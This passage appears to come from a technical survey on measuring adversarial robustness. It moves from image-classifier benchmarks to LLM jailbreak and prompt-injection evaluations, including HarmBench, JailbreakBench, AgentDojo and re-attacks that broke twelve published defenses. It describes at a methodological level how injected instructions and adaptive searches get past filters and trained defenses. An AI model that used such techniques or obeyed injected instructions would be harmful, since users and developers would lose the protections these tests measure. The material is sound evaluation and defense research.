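All these intervals account only for the random choice of test images, not for the attack gap. The MeanSparse network in second place on CIFAR-10 has a 95% interval of 74.4% to 76.1% around its AutoAttack score, but the best known estimate of its robust accuracy is 73.10%, well below that range. With a million test images, the interval would shrink to about a tenth of a point either way, but it would still be centred near 75.28%.

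Because the attack gap can never be negative, the upper end of an interval is a more reliable limit on robust accuracy than the lower end. If a network that nobody selected by its score has 70% accuracy under AutoAttack on 10,000 images, its robust accuracy on new images is very probably below 70.9%. The lower end, 69.1%, applies only to accuracy under AutoAttack, and a better attack could show that robust accuracy is far lower. If developers chose the network by its score, the upper end also needs the extra allowance for test-set reuse.

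Comparing two attacks on one network doesn't require a significance test if the question is only about the test images. On a typical CIFAR-10 defense, Liu and colleagues' ensemble broke six more images than AutoAttack. This shows that AutoAttack overstated robustness on those 10,000 images, because each adversarial example proves that the network can be fooled on that image. Sampling error matters only when estimating how large the overstatement would be on other images.

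For the adversarially trained networks that lead the L-infinity ranking, the known attack gaps are much smaller than the sampling error. The MeanSparse entries have gaps of 2 to 3 points, which are too large to be explained by sampling error on 10,000 images.

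## Fixed attack sets for language models

AutoAttack uses fixed algorithms but computes new perturbations for each network it tests. Many language model tests instead send every model the same stored text.

### How evaluators score a defense

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a chatbot produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, e-mail, or other material that the model reads while working for an innocent user. The attacker hopes the model will obey them and, for example, send money to the wrong account.

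Evaluators report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker gets what they wanted. It corresponds to one minus robust accuracy, so lower is better for the defense. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for jailbreaks, define it for one harmful request y as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f(x_i),y\big)$$

Here the x's are N prompts written to obtain y, f(x) is the model's answer, and c is a judge that returns 1 if the answer fulfills the request and 0 otherwise. A benchmark can freeze the requests, the finished prompts and the judge. It can also freeze the algorithm that writes the prompts and the number of tries it gets.

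Image classification needs no judge because the test images come with labels. For language models, the judge is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a second jailbreak benchmark, compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples. Simple text matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, HarmBench's judge 78.3%, and the best judge, the language model Llama-3-70B, 90.7%. Llama-3-70B still marked 11.6% of the harmless answers as harmful and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. Judge errors can therefore make a measured success rate too high or too low, whereas a weak attack on an image classifier always makes the defense look better than it is.

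### Why stored prompts merge two kinds of overfitting

A benchmark with stored prompts works the way RobustBench would if it had attacked a single network in 2020, saved the 10,000 altered images, and scored every later defense on those files.

With AutoAttack, an evaluator can change the images and the attack separately, and so distinguish overfitting to the images from overfitting to the attack. A stored prompt is both a test point and the output of an attack, so rewording it changes both, and the evaluator can't separate the two kinds of overfitting.

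A defense that refuses 100 stored prompts and answers everything else is the text equivalent of the program that memorised the CIFAR-10 test images. It scores a 0% attack success rate, but fails on new requests and on the old requests reworded slightly. An evaluator can tell overfitting to the requests from overfitting to the attack only if the benchmark keeps a rule for making prompts, such as a template that accepts any request. The evaluator can then try new requests in the old template, or old requests in a new one.

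Researchers still use stored prompts. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) ran the static part of its jailbreak tests on 98 HarmBench requests, each with one ready-made prompt.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Frozen: 510, with 100 for development and 410 for testing | Frozen: 100, plus 100 harmless ones on the same topics |
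| Finished prompts | Mostly written anew for each model | Archived, and reused to score defenses |
| Attack algorithm and budget | A fixed list of 18 methods | Left open |
| Judge | Frozen: a fine-tuned language model, and a text-matching check for copyrighted material | Llama-3-70B with set instructions, replaceable if a better judge appears |

HarmBench is more similar to AutoAttack. Mazeika and colleagues forbid developers to tune on the test requests or on requests that mean the same thing. They also use the same answer length throughout, because with older scoring methods, changing the length alone could change the success rate by up to 30%. In their first comparison, of 18 attack methods and 33 models, every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, and no attack worked on all the models.

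The same work shows how a defense can fit one algorithm on the list. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose words. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two Llama 2 chat models. Across all the methods together, both Llama models did better than the new model. The new model's gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including those in which a second language model rewrites the prompt.

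Five of RobustBench's eight creators worked on JailbreakBench, whose website reuses RobustBench's code. But Chao and colleagues chose not to standardise JailbreakBench's attacks, because they expected good attacks to differ between defenses. They archive the prompts each attack produced so that others can check the results. They also bar anyone who submits an attack or a defense from using the official judge, to prevent overfitting to it.

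The benchmark's first scores for defenses are its weak point. Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on an undefended model and sent them to the same model with a defense added. On a Llama 2 model, the strongest attack succeeded on 90% of requests without a defense and on 0% with SmoothLLM, which queries the model with several randomly altered copies of the prompt. They point out that reused prompts give only a lower bound on the success rate of a worst-case attacker. They also expect the archive to serve as training data for safer models, but a developer who trains on it can no longer learn much from a score on it.

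Stored prompts can also stop working without any new defense. One hand-written template that had circulated online worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open model, but on no requests to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched its models against it because it was popular.

### Twelve defenses attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks fitted to each. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defense, the team used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search or human testers, whichever it thought most likely to work. Two of the team, Carlini and Tramèr, had broken 13 image defenses in 2020, also with attacks fitted to each.

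Eight of the defenses target prompt injection in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a language model reads messages and uses tools on a user's behalf. The next table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack template with the team's automated search. The defended model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the row names another.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed template succeeds | Search succeeds |
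|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON (runs the model twice and compares) | 58% | 0% | 89% |
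| None, on Llama-3.3 70B | 57% | 35% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign (Llama-3.3 70B with further training) | 73% | 5% | 96% |
| None, on GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 0% | 75% |

The other four defenses did no better. RPO and Circuit Breakers both try to prevent jailbreaks, RPO with an optimised safety instruction and Circuit Breakers through training. On HarmBench requests, the new attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. StruQ, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, failed in every case the team tried. Data Sentinel hides a secret test inside its check of the input, and its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The new attack got past it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

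MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% with the template and 96% with their search. The comparison with plain Llama is better evidence on overfitting than the 96% rate. After further training, the template's success rate was 30 points lower than on plain Llama, but the search's was only 4 points lower, so most of the apparent gain was specific to the template or to attacks much like it.

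For most of the other rows, a wide gap doesn't show overfitting. Attack success on undefended Gemini goes from 30% to 100%, which means only that the template is a weak attack. The template never succeeds on undefended GPT-5 Mini, so a developer who tested a new filter on that model would report 0% attack success even if the filter did nothing.

The team used only 80 AgentDojo scenarios, so PIGuard's 71% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. That could change the ranking of the defenses, but it is not enough to make any of them look effective. The attacks did not need unusual resources either. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defense.

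Human testers did better still in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. The comparison favors the humans, since many people tried each scenario and the search ran once. The best single participant who tried all 29 broke 75%.

Nasr and colleagues did not test systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because an injection cannot change such a plan in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems suit fewer tasks. GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than the other models. Search attacks against it succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defense, although the team expects a larger budget to raise these rates.

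### Benchmarks that rewrite their attacks

Since then, several groups have built tests that write new prompts for each defense. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin et al., 2026) lists eight earlier prompt-injection benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and marks the attacks in all eight as static. The PIArena platform includes an attack that revises its prompts based on the defense's responses. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) keeps AgentDojo's simulated tasks but replaces its fixed injections with ones that a language model rewrites over a few rounds. The simulation records whether the agent carried out the attacker's action, so *AutoDojo* doesn't need a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded.

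*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) uses JailbreakBench's entries as starting points for an adaptive search rather than as a complete test. Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench's requests in much the same way, and these fixed requests have stayed useful longer than the fixed attack prompts.

The new tests also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the gaps were smaller than in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), on a small Qwen model, the best fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed all eight defenses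 tested, with success rates above 50%.

A benchmark that rewrites its prompts still fixes its search algorithm and budget. *AutoDojo* raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search reached 49% to 71% on four other models. The figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and models differ. *AutoDojo*'s attacker also gets less feedback, since it learns only whether an injection worked, while the other search also used the filter's confidence score. A developer could tune a defense until it withstands *AutoDojo*'s short search, just as developers can tune against AutoAttack.

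The defenses that held tend not to depend on recognising an attack. Ma and colleagues examined five defenses that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attack got through four of them but failed against Progent, which restricts the agent's use of its tools. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep a model from leaking secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary program code that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Rules of this kind do not depend on the wording of the incoming text, so they have no set of known attack prompts to overfit. Restricting what an agent may do can also stop it from doing its job, and Ma and colleagues found that most existing defenses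 either lose considerable usefulness or are insecure.

### Why text is harder to test than images

For images, the set of allowed perturbations is defined exactly. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that language models have no equivalent. An attack on an image classifier has to keep the picture recognisable, because getting a picture classified as a dog is trivial if the attacker has pasted in a dog. A chatbot should withhold bomb-making instructions whatever the user types, so researchers place almost no limit on the input.

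Without a limit on the inputs an attacker may use, language models have no agreed counterpart to the exact robust accuracy that AutoAttack tries to approach. If any input that leads to harmful text counted as a successful attack, so would pasting in harmful text and asking the model to repeat it. Excluding that case requires a judgement about which attacks are interesting, and Rando and colleagues see no universal standard for making it.

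Automated search for attacks is also weaker on language models than on image models. Gradients can guide small changes to pixels because the effects are small and smooth, but words are discrete, and people still find better attacks than algorithms do. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed APGD run on an ordinary network.

Judges give defenses a way to overfit that image benchmarks lack. A defense that filters the model's answers with a classifier similar to the official judge will score almost perfectly, even if it lets through harmful answers that the judge also misses. To prevent this, JailbreakBench bans defenses from using its judge, but a developer could train a similar model without breaking the rule.

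Rando and colleagues acknowledge that success is often easier to define for prompt injection, where the evaluator can check whether the agent sent the e-mail the attacker requested. They also discuss the counterargument that the field has moved from a toy problem to the real one. They still recommend that work aimed at scientific understanding return to narrow, formal problems where researchers can measure progress, such as jailbreaks limited to prefixes of a fixed length.

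### The case for keeping static sets

Fitted attacks take time and computing power. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GCG needs about 20 minutes on one graphics processor to write one prompt for a fairly small model. At that rate, writing one for each of HarmBench's 400 text requests would take five and a half days. Sending 400 stored prompts takes only 400 queries. Chao and colleagues made low cost a design goal so that researchers without their own hardware could take part.

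The second argument for fixed sets is repeatability. Ma and colleagues object that human-in-the-loop attacks, which Nasr and colleagues found the most effective, are neither reproducible nor scalable. Companies also update their models without notice, so the same attack may give a different result a month later, but stored prompts at least keep the attack constant.

Static attack sets are useful for regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work. Suppose a model resists 95 of 100 stored prompts before an update and 86 after it, because 11 prompts that used to fail now succeed and 2 that used to succeed now fail. The change is 2.5 standard errors by McNemar's test, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the evaluators had written new attacks for each version, the drop might have come from happening to find stronger attacks the second time.

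A low robustness score on a static set is also informative, because each stored prompt that works proves that the defense fails on that prompt. In JailbreakBench's tests, the strongest attack succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna with a filter that rejects improbable-looking text, and on 89% without it. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who are the most likely to reuse published prompts. A static set measures that protection fairly well if the developers have not trained on the same prompts.

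## Ways to keep a standard evaluation from being tuned against

A developer can't tune a defense against an attack that someone writes only after seeing the defense. Writing such attacks takes skill, so protecting a standard evaluation requires either skilled attackers or a method that doesn't depend on them.

### Attacks written by outsiders

RobustML, a website older than RobustBench, listed the robustness that developers claimed for their defenses and any evaluations that other researchers submitted, but it required no baseline attack. According to Croce and colleagues, those evaluations came too rarely for the site to give a full picture of recent work. A claim could go undisputed because the defense was strong or because nobody had tested it. Contests at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2017 and 2018 had closing dates, so they could only identify the best defenses at the time.

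RobustBench instead runs AutoAttack on every entry and adds outside attacks that researchers submit. Its maintainers also attack entries that trigger the warning flag. They say they will replace AutoAttack if another standard attack consistently beats it on many models without needing much more compute. Outside attacks reduce the attack gap only for entries that someone chooses to attack, as happened with MeanSparse.

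Some of these attacks take little work. Carlini (2024) describes a defense that a leading conference accepted even though he considered its claims impossible. He broke it three times, each time by changing one line of code. The third attack came after the developers had supplied a fix for the second.

### Automated search

Much of an expert attacker's work is trial and error. In 2021 Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated that part with a tool called A3. AutoAE runs one fixed ensemble on every defense, but A3 searches afresh for each defense, combining three kinds of building block:

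- Eight attack algorithms, including PGD, APGD, FAB and Square Attack, with their settings.
- Changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer or using BPDA to replace its gradient. An adversarial example counts only if it also fools the original network.
- Five loss functions, which A3 can aim at a chosen wrong class or at any wrong class.

A3 first tests each change to the network with a standard APGD attack and keeps the best one. Then it tries 64 attack settings on 100 images, the best 16 on 200 images, and the best 4 on 400, and keeps the best of those. It repeats this search twice on the images that are still unbroken, producing a sequence of three attacks.

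Yao and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 defenses. The table shows the robust accuracy that each left on five of them.

| Defense | Type | AutoAttack | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal et al., 8/255 | Adversarial training | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| Carmon et al., 8/255 | Adversarial training | 59.53% | 59.51% |
| Guo et al., 4/255 | Random changes to the image | 22.30% | 12.14% |
| Xiao et al., 4/255 | k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 64.91% | 63.56%, or 17.70% with more time per image |
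| Stutz et al., 0.03 | Detector | 77.64% | 39.54%, or 26.87% with eight attacks |

On ten of the 24 defenses, A3 lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 51 points more than AutoAttack. On five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the two scores differed by at most 0.08 points, and every attack A3 chose was a variation of APGD. For such networks, better settings for the known attacks seem to make almost no difference.

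The search takes a lot of computation. On Gowal's network, the finished attack ran in 226 minutes, compared with 818 for AutoAttack, but finding it took another 761 minutes. Reaching 17.70% on Xiao's network took about 64 hours in total, while AutoAttack needed less than three.

A3 can also fail to find an attack that a person would think of. Tramèr's team had reduced the accuracy of another of Xiao's networks to 0.16% with NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients. When Yao and colleagues removed NES from A3's building blocks, A3 reduced accuracy only to 2.31%. Either figure shows that the defense fails.

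Developers could still tune against A3 by running it throughout development and changing the defense until no combination of A3's building blocks worked. This is harder than tuning against four fixed attacks, because A3 adjusts to each change. But a defense that exploits a weakness shared by all the building blocks would still pass.

Language models might eventually supply attack ideas that a standard evaluation lacks. Talluri cites a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others in which the best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified attack exercises but only 13% of those using real defense code. Newer models may do considerably better.

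### Checking that the attack works

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) defines six signs that an attack has malfunctioned, all of which software can check automatically.

| Problem | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many draws |
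| Discarded success | The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a harmless image | Return the best image found |
| Search too short | The last 10 steps still produced at least 1% of the improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The image fools a simplified copy of the network but not the defense | A better copy or loss |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | A different loss |

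An evaluator checks for the first two problems on about ten images before running the full attack, because either problem would make that run useless. The other checks come afterwards. Attack software often discards successes, and Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

They tested the method on seven defenses, most of which other researchers had already shown to be weak. On 100 images per defense, the remedies reduced robust accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. The method produced no warnings for two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network.

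However, the "stuck search" warning also appeared for five RobustBench networks, on two to five of the ten images tested for each. Pintor and colleagues concluded that those evaluations were unreliable. Yet Yao and colleagues had used A3 to search for better attacks on three of the same defenses, by Carmon, Sehwag and Wu, and the scores changed by at most 0.03 points. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within 8/255, so this warning is weak evidence of an attack gap.

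The absence of warnings doesn't prove that a defense is robust either. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives a small example with two adversarially trained networks that classify pictures of clothing. The loss rose in much the same way when the two were attacked, although their robust accuracies differed substantially.

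A more direct check is to plant adversarial examples and see whether the attack finds them. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) keep the defended network except for its last layer. For each test image, they make some altered copies well inside the perturbation limit and others exactly at the limit, then train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. The resulting network gives the original image one label and the copies at the limit another, so each image has at least one adversarial example. An attack passes if it finds one for at least 95% of the images.

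The test caught eleven of thirteen weak evaluations of published defenses. On a defense by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found planted examples for only 4% of images. Some of the network's layers had kept adjusting during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found planted examples for every image, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

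The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The planted test can't detect this because its network labels every original image correctly. In the other, random guessing found planted examples for more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy. Evaluators should also report the success rate of random guessing. Passing shows only that an attack can find examples of the planted kind, and real ones may be harder to find.

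### Ranking the attacks

Choosing a stronger attack requires knowing which attacks are strong. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. Their optimality score compares each attack with the best results in the pool. With ρ for clean accuracy, ε₀ for the budget at which the pool's best results bring accuracy to zero, and A for the area under the curve of robust accuracy up to ε₀,

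$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}}$$

Suppose a network classifies five images correctly, and the pool's best attacks fool it with changes of 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8 steps. Then ε₀ is 8, and the area under the best curve is the average of these changes, 4.8. Another attack needs 3, 4, 5 and 8 steps and fails on the last image, which counts as 8, so its area is 5.6. This attack's optimality is (8 − 5.6)/(8 − 4.8), or 75%.

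Under L-infinity on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD scored highest, at 97.6%. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks still finds more than any single one. The score is relative to the pool of attacks, which are all gradient-based, so it can't reveal a weakness they all share.

Different versions of the same attack scored very differently. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in a library called ART scored about 26%, because ART restarts the search five times by default, which uses up the allowance. On ImageNet under L-infinity, the original scored only 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%, because the original used cross-entropy by default and AdvLib used DLR. *Evaluating the Evaluators* advises practitioners to audit attack code before relying on it. A high robustness score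 from an unfamiliar library may only mean that its version of the attack is weak.

Attacks can also overfit to defenses. Croce and colleagues worry about this for two much-used networks, one from Madry's team and one trained with TRADES. If attacks fit those networks best, newer defenses will look more robust by comparison, and a leaderboard will exaggerate progress. AttackBench averages each attack's score over five CIFAR-10 networks or four ImageNet networks, so tuning an attack to one network does little to raise its score. But those networks are public, and attack designers could tune to all of them. Choosing attacks on one group of networks and testing them on another, as Scionis and colleagues did, is a stronger safeguard.

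Comparing attacks can also show which parts of AutoAttack account for its results. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues added AutoAttack's four attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the share of images broken at 8/255 on an adversarially trained network and on one that masks its gradients. The last column gives the average number of forward and backward passes per image on the first network.

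| Attacks run | Adversarially trained | Masked gradients | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 64.3% | 196 |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 75.6% | 1,440 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 75.6% | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 86.5% | 6,683 |

FAB and Square Attack used 78% of the passes on the adversarially trained network and broke no further images. The result was almost the same on two other adversarially trained networks. Melis and colleagues suggest that the extra computation isn't worthwhile for such networks. But dropping Square Attack from a leaderboard would remove the attack that exposed the masked network, along with the warning flag that depends on it. Developers could use the two APGD attacks for everyday work and save the others for the final test, so that it includes attacks the defense had not been tuned on.

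### Hidden images and hidden attacks

Kaggle's private test data shows that hiding test examples can work. RobustBench could do the same, because its maintainers already rerun the networks that developers submit. They would have scored about a hundred CIFAR-10 networks so far on a hidden set of 10,000 images. For that many networks chosen in advance, the formula for test-set reuse limits the error to 2.0 points. Developers would learn from earlier scores, which could raise the error, but a mechanism like the Ladder would limit what they learned. The main difficulty would be collecting images exactly as hard as the old ones. Hidden images would not reduce the attack gap.

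Hiding the attack is harder to justify. A robust defense should hold even when everyone knows the attack, so secrecy matters only for defenses that fit known attacks. It helps there because developers can't tune against an attack they haven't seen. But a hidden attack with fixed settings is still weaker than one written for the defense, so its failure would be little evidence that the defense is robust.

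Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the attack, such as the oversized perturbations in an early attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Evaluators could publish the adversarial images without the attack, so that anyone could check that each image stays within the perturbation budget and fools the network. But developers could train on the published images, so the evaluators would have to replace the attack from time to time.

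New attacks already provide a similar test without secrecy. MALT came out a year after the top network in the CIFAR-100 ranking, so that network's developers could not have tuned against it. This evidence comes late, and only if someone runs the new attack on old defenses.

### Certificates

A certificate avoids the attack gap because it is a proof and doesn't depend on a search. Tuning against a correct certificate can't create such a gap, since a developer can raise the score only by making the network provably robust on more images. The developer could still overfit the budget, or overfit the test images as the program that stores them all does.

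Certificates give only a loose lower bound on robust accuracy for ordinary networks, and networks trained to be certified have low clean accuracy. For the adversarially trained models that lead the leaderboards, certificates give no useful lower bound. Certification software can also contain errors. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a test by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established verifiers. An evaluator can catch some of these errors by attacking the certified images, since a single successful attack would prove that the certificate is wrong.

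### Testing one new defense

Suppose a team has an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that scores 70.0% under AutoAttack, and adds a layer that removes small variations in the network's internal values. Before testing, the team states that the threat model is L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 by an attacker who knows everything about the network. It chooses the layer's settings on 5,000 held-out training images, using only the two APGD attacks. It uses the test images and all other attacks only after the design is final.

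| Step | Test | Invented result | What the team may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradient checks on ten images | Zero gradients on three | Nothing yet; the attack needs BPDA |
| 2 | Planted adversarial examples | APGD finds 88%, APGD with BPDA 98%, random guessing 20% | Only attacks with BPDA can support a robustness claim |
| 3 | AutoAttack on 10,000 test images | 72.5% | A score to compare with the leaderboard |
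| 4 | Automated search | 71.9% | Robust accuracy on these images is at most 71.9% |
| 5 | Attack written for the layer, and images transferred from the original network | 70.9% | At most 70.9% |
| 6 | Same search and comparable attacks on the original network | 70.0% | The layer adds about 0.9 points under the attacks tried |
| 7 | Both networks on CIFAR-10.1 | 49.7% and 49.0% | No sign that the gain depends on the old images |
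| 8 | Both networks at 4/255 and 12/255 | Similar gain at 4/255, none at 12/255 | The gain holds at 4/255 and 8/255 only |
| 9 | Certificates | None for a network this large | No lower limit on robust accuracy |

Steps 1 and 2 come first because they take little computation and can prevent a useless full run. A team that stopped after step 3 would have reported a gain of 2.5 points, most of which was an attack gap. If step 5 had left 69.5%, the team would have had no evidence that the layer adds robustness, whatever its leaderboard rank.

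Step 6 needs a paired comparison. If 295 images survive only on the new network and 205 only on the original, the gain of 0.9 points is four standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 1.3 points. This result still applies to only one pair of networks. To claim that the layer improves robustness in general, the team would have to add it to several separately trained networks, because the training seed alone can shift a score by half a point.

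The result on CIFAR-10.1 is much less certain. If the networks disagree on 100 of its 2,000 images, the 0.7-point gain is only 1.4 standard errors. The new images are consistent with a real gain but don't confirm it.

Finally, the team publishes the network, the attack code and the adversarial images. Its main claim is that no attack the team tried reduced accuracy below 70.9% on the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. Anyone who finds an adversarial example for one of the images that withstood these attacks can lower that figure.
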